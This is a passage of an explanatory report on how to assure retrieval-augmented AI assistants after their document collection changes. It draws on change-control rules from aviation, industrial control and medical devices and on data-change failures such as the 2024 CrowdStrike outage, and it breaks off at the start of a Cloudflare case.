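# Assurance of retrieval-augmented AI assistants when their knowledge base changes

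## What is a retrieval-augmented assistant, and what changes when its documents change?

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers a question by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and having a language model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique (RAG for short) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Organisations now use it to answer staff questions from their own manuals, policies and guidelines. According to a figure cited in *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), 60% of enterprise systems built around language models include some form of RAG.

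Much of the appeal of retrieval is that the documents are easy to change. A language model by itself has only the knowledge it gained in training, and adding more requires further training. With retrieval, someone can change the assistant's answers by replacing a file. This also makes the answers harder to vouch for. Anyone who changes safety-critical software must normally work out what the change affects, check the system again and get approval before use. With a retrieval-augmented assistant, a pharmacist who corrects one paragraph of a guideline can alter what the assistant tells a nurse, even though nobody has retrained the model or changed the code.

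### From a question to an answer

This report uses an invented example throughout. A hospital runs a medicines assistant for its doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The assistant's knowledge base, the collection of documents it may draw on, holds prescribing guidelines, ward protocols and product leaflets, totalling 10,000 passages. The hospital's pharmacists have written 400 test questions and approved an answer to each. A nurse asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose of drug A for an adult. The current guideline gives 40 mg.

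Before the nurse types anything, software cuts every document into passages, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding model, which is a neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The stored vectors form the index.

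When the question arrives, an embedding model also turns it into a vector, and a component called the retriever scores passages by how close their vectors are to it. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions. The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. In the hospital, k is 5.

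The software puts those five passages into a prompt with the question, and the language model, called the generator, writes the answer. The generator receives only five of the knowledge base's 10,000 passages. Deployed systems often have more parts. Xu and colleagues describe components that rewrite the question before the search, re-rank the results, or filter the retrieved text and the finished answer, but the order of work stays much the same.

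Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, write the whole process in one line:

y = G(q, R(q, C))

C is the corpus, meaning the documents in the knowledge base, and q is the question. The retriever R takes q and C and returns a handful of passages. The generator G takes q and those passages and returns the answer y. Kim and colleagues also attach settings to each component. The settings of R include the embedding model, the length of the passages and k. Those of G include the version of the language model and its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is.

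Suppose a new corpus C′ replaces C, while G, R and all their settings stay the same. The software rebuilds the affected part of the index, so "R stays fixed" means that the retrieval procedure is unchanged, even though the vectors it searches may differ. For the nurse's question, R(q, C′) may contain different passages from R(q, C). If it does, G receives different text and may write a different answer. The answer may also stay the same, either because R returns the same five passages in the same order or because G writes the same answer from a different set of five.

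Lewis and colleagues tested this by building one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates, then asked one unchanged model who held each post, with each index.

| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

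They presented the result as an advantage of the design, which it is, but it also shows that replacing C can reverse most of a system's answers on a topic while every other part stays the same. The 12% matters to a hospital because the system still gave the former leader's name for about ten of the 82 posts after the swap. The name could have come from the new documents, since a 2018 article on a presidency still mentions earlier presidents, or from the model itself, which had retained older facts from training.

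That second possibility points to G's own knowledge, which the formula leaves implicit. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. G's knowledge helps when it is right, but it also means that correcting the knowledge base does not by itself guarantee a corrected answer.

The other complication is chance. The formula treats y as fully determined by q and C, but Xu and colleagues point out that both retrieval and generation can vary from run to run, because large indexes often use approximate search and language models usually pick their words partly at random. A nurse who asks the same question twice may get two different answers from the same documents, so a single different answer after an update does not prove that the update caused the change.

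### Which changes count as updates

People alter these systems in several ways, and the formula helps to keep them apart.

| Change | What it alters | An update here? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, editing or withdrawing a document | C | Yes |
| Cutting the same documents into passages differently | Settings of R | No |
| Replacing the embedding model | Settings of R | No |
| Changing k | Settings of R | No |
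| Replacing the generator | G | No |

A snapshot is the complete assistant, including its documents and settings, at one moment. Ning and Li (2026) use "snapshot" in much the same way in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, for a fixed system paired with one particular corpus. From here on, "update" means any addition, edit or removal of documents that produces a new snapshot without retraining.

The other changes in the table can also alter answers, sometimes substantially. A new embedding model rearranges the whole index, and a larger k gives the generator more text, some of it useful and some distracting. But an engineer makes these changes deliberately, in a configuration file or in code, much like the software changes that existing procedures cover. Xu and colleagues distinguish similarly between the pipeline, which its developers revise occasionally, and the data, which may change continuously.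 A team that changes both at once will struggle to tell which one altered an answer.

A small edit to a document can change many passages in the index. Suppose the software cuts documents every 200 words, and someone inserts a two-sentence warning near the top of a guideline. Every later cut in that document now falls in a different place, so most of its passages have slightly different text and new vectors. This is still an update, because the rule for cutting has not changed.

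Retrieval of unchanged documents is more predictable, at least when the retriever compares vectors exactly. Adding other passages can change an old passage's rank for a given question, but not its score. Adding one passage can therefore push at most one old passage out of the top five for any question, and removing one lets in at most one other. A new guideline split into twelve passages could in principle replace all five. Keyword search doesn't guarantee these limits, because it commonly weights words by how rare they are across the whole collection, so new documents change the scores of old ones.

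Some assistants also search the live web or an outside database. Their C can change without anyone in the organisation deciding to change it, and Xu and colleagues note that checking such sources thoroughly would usually take too long while a user waits for an answer. The hospital in the example controls all its documents, which makes its problem easier than many real ones.

### Terms for checking a system

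Assurance terms come from systems and software engineering and predate these assistants. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), a shared vocabulary from three standards bodies, collects the usual definitions.

Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation is confirmation that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The hospital might verify that the assistant names a source document for every dose it states, and still find in validation that nurses on a night shift cannot use it safely. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, treats verification as support for a later conclusion that software is validated, and expects developers to re-establish that conclusion after even a small change to the software (*General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002).

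A baseline is a formally approved version, fixed at a particular time, that people may change only through a formal procedure. Every edit to the hospital's documents creates a new snapshot, but a snapshot becomes a baseline only when someone with the authority approves it. The hospital's baseline is the snapshot on which its pharmacists approved the 400 answers.

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to look for faults the change introduced. In the hospital, this means asking the 400 questions again after an update and comparing the new answers with the approved ones.

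An assurance case is a structured, auditable argument that a system satisfies some claim, set out with its evidence and assumptions. The hospital might claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for checking doses on a ward, and use the results on the 400 questions as part of the evidence. It could easily overlook that it is also assuming the assistant on the ward draws on the same documents as the one the pharmacists tested, which will no longer be true after the next update.

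### A lower maximum dose

Suppose a new guideline lowers the maximum daily dose of drug A from 40 mg to 20 mg. The hospital adds the guideline to the knowledge base and changes nothing else. Of the 400 approved answers, the one that gives 40 mg is now wrong, and the assistant should stop giving it. This update can go wrong in at least three ways.

**The old passage is still retrieved.** The 40 mg figure probably appears in other documents besides the old guideline. If a ward protocol, a training handout and several leaflets repeat it, their passages can fill all five places and leave the new one in sixth. The nurse then reads 40 mg, with a reference to a real hospital document. Withdrawing the old guideline removes only one copy, and if somebody deletes the file but its passages stay in the index, the retriever will keep returning them. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of stale data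 as a common real-world problem, where one knowledge base contains both outdated documents and recent revisions.

**Both versions are retrieved and mixed.** The prompt now contains both 20 mg and 40 mg. The generator's answer may give either dose, or combine them into something neither document supports, such as a usual maximum of 20 mg that a doctor may raise to 40 mg. Kim and colleagues argue that a robust system should resolve the conflict or at least point it out. To do so, the generator needs information about which passage is newer, but splitting documents into passages can remove it. If the date is on the title page and the dose is on page nine, they end up in different passages, and unless the software attaches the date to every passage, the prompt gives two doses without dates. Xu and colleagues recommend archiving superseded versions and checking new material for contradictions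 before it enters the index. These steps would catch the replaced guideline more readily than they would catch a sentence in a training handout.

**An unrelated answer changes.** A doctor asks how to dose a different drug, B, in a patient with poor kidney function. Before the update, the fifth-ranked passage, scoring 0.71, warned against combining B with a common painkiller in such patients. The new guideline for drug A has a paragraph on kidney function that scores 0.72 for this question. That paragraph pushes the warning down to sixth, outside the top five, so the answer on drug B omits the warning, though it is still fluent and properly sourced. Every document in the knowledge base is correct. The question does not mention drug A, so someone reviewing the new guideline would have little reason to think of this question.

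Adding documents to a collection can change an assistant's answers even when nobody edits the existing documents. Ning and Li enlarged a collection of web pages from one part to seven, leaving the original pages in place and keeping the number of retrieved documents at eight. Before the enlargement, the system answered one question with *The Devastator* in both of two runs. With the larger collection, it answered *The Executor* both times, a plausible name that belongs to a different ship. The added pages also corrected other answers. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system had twice replied that it did not know, but with the larger collection it gave the right actor both times. How often adding documents changes answers has to be measured.

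The hospital's regression test will reveal the lost warning only if one of its questions depends on that warning. With five passages per question, 400 questions can draw on at most 2,000 different passages, so at least 8,000 of the original 10,000 are not used in any approved answer.

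## What must be checked again when safety-critical software is changed?

The FDA analysed 3,140 US medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. Of those, 192 (79%) resulted from defects introduced by changes to the software after its initial production and distribution.

These figures do not show how risky any single change was, because the FDA did not report how many changes manufacturers made in those years. A product may go through dozens of changes after its first release, so changes would account for many defects even if each one were fairly safe. Still, better testing before the first release would not have prevented most of these recalls.

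The FDA argued that software needs tighter control than hardware. It warned that because software is so quick to change, people come to think they can easily correct its faults, and managers may conclude that it needs looser control. A knowledge base is even quicker to change, and the person changing it does not have to be a programmer.

Aviation, industrial control, carmaking and medicine each have rules for changing software, and these rules all require similar work in a similar order. Data that a supplier delivers separately from the code often has its own rules, which the next section covers.

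### The usual sequence

An ordinary software change at the hospital illustrates the order of work. The assistant abbreviates micrograms to "µg", which a hurried reader can mistake for "mg" (milligrams), a unit a thousand times larger. The hospital wants to change the display code so that it writes "micrograms" in full.

| Step | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Change request | A pharmacist describes the change and the reason for it. |
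| Impact analysis | An engineer looks for anything else the change could affect. A separate filter blocks answers with doses above a set limit, and it finds doses by searching the displayed text for "mg" or "µg". It would miss a dose in "micrograms". |
| Classification | The team judges how serious the consequences could be. This decides how much checking the change needs and who must approve it. |
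| Modification | A programmer changes the display code and the filter. |
| Re-verification | Testers check both against their requirements. They also check the printed ward summary, which reuses the displayed text. |
| Regression testing | Testers repeat earlier tests of the rest of the assistant, in case the analysis missed something. |
| Approval | Someone with the authority to do so reviews the records and accepts the new version. |
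| Release | The new version becomes the baseline for the next change. |

Someone usually also has to authorise the request before work starts. The impact analysis matters most because it sets the scope of nearly every later step. If the engineer overlooks the filter, nobody repairs it, and only a regression test with an excessive dose in micrograms would reveal the fault.

### How engineers find what a change affects

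IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines impact analysis as determining how a change to one function or component will affect others, in the same system or elsewhere. The FDA uses the term regression analysis for reviewing the requirements, design, code and test records to identify which tests to run again.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) puts the idea formally. Let x be the old version of something, P a property that x is known to have, and x′ the modified version. A regression analysis is a function

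R_P(x, x′) ∈ {✓, ✗, ?}

Roughly, ✓ means that x′ still has property P, ✗ means that it has lost it, and "?" means that someone must check. In the hospital example, P might be "the filter blocks every dose above the limit". For a change to the screen's colour, the engineer can return ✓ without running a test. For the change to "micrograms", an engineer who has read the filter's code can return ✗, and one who hasn't should return "?".

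An analysis that returned "?" for every property would never be wrong, but the team would have to check everything again. Each tick saves the team a check, but a wrong tick is dangerous because nobody will look at that property again. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) describes a deliberately cautious tool for choosing tests. In safety-critical work, its designers preferred running unnecessary tests to leaving out a necessary one by mistake.

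In that approach, a tool records which pieces of code each test uses as it runs. When a programmer later changes a piece of code, the tool looks up the tests that depend on it. In a small example with three functions, a change to Zero or Succ may affect One, so the tests of One need repeating even though nobody has edited it.

Such links between requirements, code and tests are called traceability. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues rank traceability information and relevant documentation as most important, and warn that impact analysis is extremely difficult and costly without them. In their procedure, an engineer follows the links from the proposed change to the code, the user documentation, the tests and any earlier safety analyses. The team then assesses the risks of the change, including the risk of doing nothing.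 That risk would be serious for the hospital's new guideline on drug A, because the assistant keeps giving nurses the old maximum of 40 mg while the team checks the guideline.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes such analysis at a company that makes industrial control systems. Hundreds of engineers around the world work on its software, which dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. They must analyse every change to the source code before making it. The collected analyses form a crucial part of the safety case, the argument for the system's safety that the company presents to an external assessor. For each analysis, engineers fill in a form with details that include which code files they will modify, which shared library items the change affects, and how it affects the system's general functions.

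*Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) describes a very similar form at a large power and automation company, where engineers must also name the system requirements involved and the tests that will show whether the change is correct. Each completed form therefore links requirements to tests, and later engineers can reuse those links.

### Aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in December 2011, and its European equivalent is ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Developers assign each piece of software a level according to how severe the consequences of its failure could be, with level A the most demanding.

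The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out what a company should do when it modifies software that the agency approved under earlier versions of the standard. The company first reviews how the old software has performed in service, plans how to resolve any safety-related problems, and corrects known deficiencies in its development process. It then carries out a change impact analysis, as described in section 12.1 of DO-178C, to establish the extent of the modifications, their effects and the verification they require. After performing that verification, it summarises the analysis in either the certification plan for the software or the closing summary of the certification work. The FAA harmonised this advice, as far as practicable, with the European version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using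 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which is optional, describes the impact analysis in more detail. The analysis should start from an identified, released baseline and cover changes to requirements, design and code, as well as to the processor, development tools, test environment and configuration data. For requirements, design and code, the engineer should consider the items the change affects as well as those it modifies. On this view, a team that edited no code could still need an impact analysis, for instance because it had adopted a new version of a tool.

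In a draft circular, the FAA (2009) explained how to classify a change to an approved aircraft design as minor or major by analyzing the change and assessing its severity. The classification determines the approval process, including when and how closely the FAA takes part.

### Industrial control

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for much industrial equipment, including systems that shut down a plant when something goes wrong. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. Part 3 covers software, and its clause 7.8 covers changes to it.

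The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, lists the evidence an assessor should look for under that clause. The developer may begin only with an authorised request, which identifies the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then identifies the affected parts of the software and the checks they need. If the change affects safety, the developer must return to an earlier phase of the work. If a requirement changes, for example, the developer goes back to the requirements and repeats the phases that follow. The plan must name the people who will make, approve and validate the change, and give evidence of their competence.

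The standard also has a table of techniques for modification, graded by SIL. The IEC (1997) set out these grades in a late draft of the first edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify changed module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify affected modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Revalidate complete system | – | R | HR | HR |
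| Software configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |

R means recommended, HR means highly recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must give a reason and agree it with the assessor. The 61508 Association's guide lists the same three kinds of re-checking for the 2010 edition and adds regression testing.

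In the third and fourth rows, the scope of re-checking grows with the stakes. At SIL 1, a developer could check only the changed module if the impact analysis supported doing so. At SIL 3, the developer should validate the complete system again even if the analysis found only one affected module. This costs much more, but it protects against a mistaken analysis, which matters for retrieval-augmented assistants if their impact analyses turn out to be unreliable.

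Higher levels also require assessors with greater independence. For SIL 1, a person who took no part in the work is enough. For SIL 4, the 61508 Association's guide recommends a separate organisation and advises against relying on a separate department of the same company.

Configuration management, the fifth row, means tracking which version of each component the system uses. Under another checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), developers trace every change to the request that prompted it, record its justification and approval, and keep master copies of the released software, its data and its documentation for as long as that release is in use. With these copies, a hospital could reconstruct the assistant as it was when it gave a particular answer months earlier.

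According to a note in the 1997 draft, software, unlike hardware, is never maintained but "always modified". Under that definition, people must follow the procedure even for changes that feel like routine upkeep to them, such as replacing an outdated guideline.

### Medical devices and cars

The FDA's guidance on software validation covers software in medical devices, software that is itself a device, and software that manufacturers use in production. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that changes software should show that the change is correct and that it has not harmed "unchanged but vulnerable portions" of the system. The manufacturer uses regression analysis to identify these portions, then runs regression tests on them.

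The amount of rechecking depends on the change, the risk, and the quality of the manufacturer's records. Good documentation of how the parts of a system fit together can narrow the search for affected parts. Without the original tests and results, a manufacturer has nothing to repeat or compare, and the FDA warns that this can significantly raise the cost of validating a change. The manufacturer is ultimately responsible, whoever does the work. The FDA prefers reviewers who did not design or build what they review.

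The 2002 guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must by law validate their software. Since February 2026, US rules for medical device quality systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements. A later FDA guidance replaces only section 6 of the 2002 document, which covers software for production and quality systems, so the advice on changes to devices remains in place. Some changes to a device also need a new FDA review before sale, though manufacturers can sometimes get them approved in advance, as a later section explains.

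IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, similarly requires the manufacturer to verify each change and repeat any earlier verification that the change has invalidated. For cars, part 8 of ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis for each change request before authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request.

Myklebust and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 uses "change" for an alteration during a product's life and "modification" for one that creates a new product from an existing one, while IEC 61508 defines neither word. Despite the differences in terminology, they found that most safety standards had the same requirements for impact analysis. IEC 61508 and several others gave no guidance on how to carry out or document the analysis, which lets developers agree a method with their assessor but leaves newcomers "totally in the dark".

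The rules for aviation, industrial control and US medical devices compare as follows.

| Rules | What triggers re-checking | How far it must reach | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, with FAA advice | A modification to approved software; FAA best practice also covers changes to tools, hardware and configuration data | Everything that the impact analysis identifies, including unmodified items that the change affects | The FAA, with closer or looser involvement depending on whether the change is minor or major |
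| IEC 61508-3 | Any modification to released software | Changed modules, then affected modules, then the complete system as the SIL rises | People named in the plan; assessors with more independence at higher SILs |
| FDA, *General Principles of Software Validation* | Any change, however small | The change itself, and unchanged portions that it could harm | The manufacturer, preferably after independent review; the FDA too for some changes |

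All of them require an impact analysis, even for a small change. A developer can skip much of the later checking, but only after finding good reasons why the change cannot affect the parts left unchecked.

### Four assumptions behind the rules

Nobody wrote these rules for retrieval-augmented assistants. They work well when the software meets certain conditions, which are seldom explicit in the rules. Four of these conditions matter for what follows.

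**The first assumption is that engineers can trace dependencies**, meaning they can find out before testing which parts of the system and which earlier tests a change might affect. This is feasible for program code because one function usually has to name another to use it. However, *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study which found that practitioners mostly assess by hand how changes affect their assurance cases, and sometimes have no traceability information at all. In the hospital, the software could record which five passages each approved answer used. If someone edited one of those passages, engineers could use the record to find the answers at risk. They could not have found the answer on drug B this way, because the passage that displaced the painkiller warning did not exist when the software made the record.

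**Assumption 2: Unchanged parts behave as before.** A part that nobody has modified, and that does not depend on anything modified, still does what it did when it passed its tests. To check this, the rules also call for regression tests and, at high integrity levels, validation of the complete system. But regression tests rely on a narrower assumption, that an unchanged system gives the same result when a test is repeated, and this may not hold for the hospital's assistant.

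**Assumption 3: Every requirement has a definite pass or fail.** The FDA calls the expected result an essential element of a test, and wants testers to define it beforehand so that anyone can later confirm whether the software passed. Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors look for a recorded pass, or the reasons for a failure, for every test. The dose filter fits this assumption well because it either blocks 50 mg or does not. An answer in ordinary prose is harder to mark as a pass or fail. If the approved answer is "20 mg a day" and the assistant replies "up to 20 mg in 24 hours, less in frail patients", a pharmacist has to decide whether the addition is correct, and two pharmacists may disagree. An update can also change the right answer, as the new guideline did for drug A, and a test that still uses the old expected result will then fail a correct answer.

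**Assumption 4: Releases are infrequent.** None of these rules limits how often a developer may release a new version, but every release needs an authorised request, an analysis, tests, records and approval, and the work can be slow. Myklebust and colleagues report that inadequate impact analyses have delayed products by months or even years. They propose a faster method, with a new analysis in each development cycle of one to four weeks. The hospital might update its documents every working day. If a pharmacist took one minute to read each of the 400 answers, a full check would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Over 250 working days, the reading would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time job, not counting the time needed to investigate wrong answers. Saving the updates for a weekly batch would cut the reading to about 350 hours a year, but a lower maximum dose could then take a week to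 reach the ward.

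## How do regulated industries handle data that changes while the software stays the same?

Airlines replace the navigation databases in their aircraft every 28 days without recertifying the software that reads them. Runways close and approach procedures change, so a pilot with last month's data might follow a procedure that no longer exists. The hospital also needs to put new information into a system without repeating every check on it. Aviation does this by approving the data separately from the software, and railways do something similar. This approach relies on properties of the data that are easy to take for granted, and some well-documented failures followed when those properties were missing.

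### Navigation databases

An aircraft's navigation database describes runways, radio beacons, waypoints (named positions that define a route) and procedures for departing from and approaching airports. National authorities publish changes that take effect on agreed dates 28 days apart. Specialist companies then compile the information into files for each type of equipment.

The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) recommends approving a data supplier's process, under a standard called DO-200B, instead of treating every new file as a change to the aircraft's design. The supplier submits its procedures for obtaining, processing and delivering data, and the FAA reviews them and issues a letter of acceptance. New data can then go onto aircraft without a fresh design approval. The FAA still treats new data as a design change if an error in it could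 affect safety and the supplier has no approved process. It doesn't expect this to work for databases that need more than one update a year. Aircraft had relied on such databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no means of overseeing them until 2005.

The process starts from data quality requirements, which cover seven characteristics.

| Characteristic | What it settles for a runway or waypoint |
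|---|---|
| Accuracy | How far the recorded position may be from the true one |
| Resolution | How many digits the file records |
| Assurance level | How confident users must be that nothing has corrupted the value |
| Timeliness | The period for which the data is valid |
| Completeness | Which airports and procedures the file must include |
| Traceability | Where the value came from |
| Format | How the file arranges values so that the equipment can read them |

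The maker of the equipment usually writes these requirements, because it knows what its software needs. For example, Avidyne's *Aeronautical Database Declarations* applies the company's requirements for its avionics equally to data from outside suppliers.

Data passes from the national authority to a data provider, then to the equipment maker and finally to the airline. A company that prepares data for others in this chain can hold a Type 1 letter, which covers its process. A Type 2 letter also lists the equipment the data is compatible with, and an airline can use this letter as evidence that a database is fit to load. A supplier need not revalidate data from a company with a letter or from an official government source, but it must verify and validate data from anywhere else before delivery.

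Each supplier must also confirm that incoming data is uncorrupted, protect it in storage, and give the recipient a way to check it again. A common method is a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the whole file and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit has changed in transit, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. Matching numbers indicate that the file arrived as sent, but the check cannot detect errors that were already in the sender's copy.

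Every release lists its known deviations, such as procedures the supplier has deleted because of errors, and the airline must review the list before loading the data. A supplier that confirms an error with possible safety effects must report it within 72 hours. An airline may add its own data, but it is solely responsible for that data, and the supplier must not pass it to anyone else. Changes to the quality requirements go back through change control for the equipment.

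DO-200B is not meant to guarantee the quality of the data that governments publish. If an authority published the wrong length for a runway, even a perfect process would deliver that error to every aircraft. The FAA holds the airline ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data is good enough for its intended use.

The hospital could borrow much of this. It could record who issued each guideline, when it expires and whether the file in the index matches the one the committee approved. With requirements for timeliness and traceability, the hospital might well have caught the old training handout that still gave 40 mg for drug A. But those requirements would not establish what the assistant does with a correct guideline. Aviation does not have to check the equivalent in each 28-day cycle because engineers have already established what the navigation software does with correct data.

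### How engineers verify software for data that does not exist yet

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, deals with this question most directly in its rules for parameter data items, which are tables or settings that the software reads from a separate file. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), developers may verify such a file separately from the program if they meet certain conditions. They must write requirements that define the file's structure and the limits on its values, then show that the program handles values within those limits and withstands files with an invalid structure.

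After that, developers check the file separately. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, describes these checks in *Annex A Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022). The file must contain everything the requirements define and nothing else. Each value must be correct and consistent with the others. For software at levels A to C, developers also need evidence that their checks covered every element. The forum likens this to the rule that tests must exercise all of a program's code.

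The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives an example from engine control. A sensor measures air pressure so that the software can calculate fuel flow, and a wrong measurement can make the engine flame out. Each sensor comes off the production line slightly different, so the manufacturer measures it and loads a table of corrections. There could be thousands of possible tables, too many to create in advance. The software requirements therefore specify the table's size and the range of its values, and engineers verify the program against those. The actual values arrive after certification, and the factory checks them during the product's acceptance test.

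The argument has a simple logical form. Let f be the software, x the inputs it receives in use, and D the set of permitted data files. The developer shows once that

for every d in D and every x, f(x, d) meets the requirements that apply to d.

When a new file d′ arrives, someone checks that d′ belongs to D and that its values are correct. Nobody has to test f again, because the developer has already verified it for all of D. The fixed format and bounded ranges define D precisely enough for a computer to check membership. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) directs the agency's engineers to confirm that a developer meets all the conditions for separate verification. The developer must also have a way to determine when a data change requires new work on the program.

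Checking that d′ belongs to D does not show that its values are correct. The forum gives the example of a flight control system whose data describes how the mechanical parts were adjusted on one particular aircraft. The program typically rejects impossible values, but a wrong value within the valid range could still affect safety, so the aircraft manufacturer has to verify that the values are correct.

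Railways make the same division. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software that replaced EN 50128 in 2023, has separate requirements for systems that engineers configure with application data. One example is an interlocking, which stops signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. A supplier can install the same generic program at many stations and describe each station's tracks, points and signals in a data file. Engineers verify the generic program for the kinds of layout it supports, then check each station's data against its track plan and test the result. Checking the file's format is not enough, because a correctly formatted file could still name the wrong set of points.

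The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, has tried to apply this thinking across industries. Its *Data Safety Guidance* treats data itself as a possible cause of accidents. A team lists the kinds of data its system uses and considers what could happen if each lost a property such as accuracy, completeness or timeliness. The more serious the outcome, the more assurance that data needs. For the hospital, an out-of-date dosing guideline would rank high and an out-of-date canteen menu very low. The latest edition, *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 3)* (2026), counts AI systems among the potentially hazardous uses of data and mentions bias, poisoning and omission in training data. This kind of analysis can rank the hospital's documents by risk, but it cannot supply the missing proof about f.

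### When data changes escape control

The failures below each broke a different part of the argument about f and D.

**Clinical alerts.** Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a records system that reminded doctors to order tests. One reminder concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It was meant to appear if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. The rule recognised amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code became 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

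Existing patients kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have triggered a reminder for a year anyway. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly as people stopped and started the drug, and nobody noticed until February 2013, when a researcher happened to demonstrate the feature and it failed. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) estimated from the normal pattern that the system should have issued 33,293 reminders during the fault. It issued 23,519, so 9,774 were missing, or about 29%. The number of patients affected was probably much smaller, since one patient can trigger several reminders.

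A check of the drug table alone would have found no error, because 7099 was a valid code. The fault was a mismatch between the table and a rule that depended on it. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that trace how a changed code affects every rule that uses it, which amounts to impact analysis for data.

In another case at the same hospital, someone added two conditions, apparently by accident, to a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds. One condition concerned gender and the other smoking, but neither specified a value to match, so the rule could never apply. Over 850 days the system failed to issue about 177,000 reminders. Staff were supposed to log every edit by hand, but the log had no entry for this one, and the automatic audit record was faulty. Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. They suspect that an engineer meant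 to edit a different rule, in which case testing at the time would have covered only that other rule.

A third fault produced too many reminders. After a server restarted, an outside service that classified drugs began reporting that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin. The system then recommended drugs in that class to heart patients already taking them. Users complained almost immediately, but the hospital took weeks to find the cause. People seem to notice a wrong message much sooner than a missing one, such as the painkiller warning lost from the answer about drug B.

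Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the senior doctors responsible for hospital computing. Of these, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields for some of them. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so their answers can't show how common these faults are across hospitals. A later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar patterns in other organisations and record systems, again with updates to codes and values among the causes.

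CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It frequently sends out files of patterns that help the software recognise new attacks, and says this content "is configuration data; it is not code". Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the software with the current pattern files. Later files reach customers without a new version of the software.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a new type of pattern in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. For months this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never read the missing one. The company's automated tests were 12 fixed cases that used the same wildcard. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a pattern with a real condition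 in the 21st field. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its memory area and crashed Windows.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of those running Windows, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*. The outage disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. By 29 July, the number of the affected product's Windows installations online had returned to about 99% of its level in the week before the update.

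CrowdStrike's validator checked the new patterns in the file against the definition before release and passed them because they had the expected 21 fields. But the validator and the program had different versions of D. Months of successful updates had not exposed the mismatch because none of them used the part of D where the two versions differed. The company has since added checks on the number of fields, both when it builds the program and while the program runs. It also now runs tests with a real condition in every field and releases each file to a small group of machines first.

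**Cloudflare.** Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to score a request, and Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes to keep up with attackers. The file normally had about 60 features, and the program allowed at most 200 to save memory.

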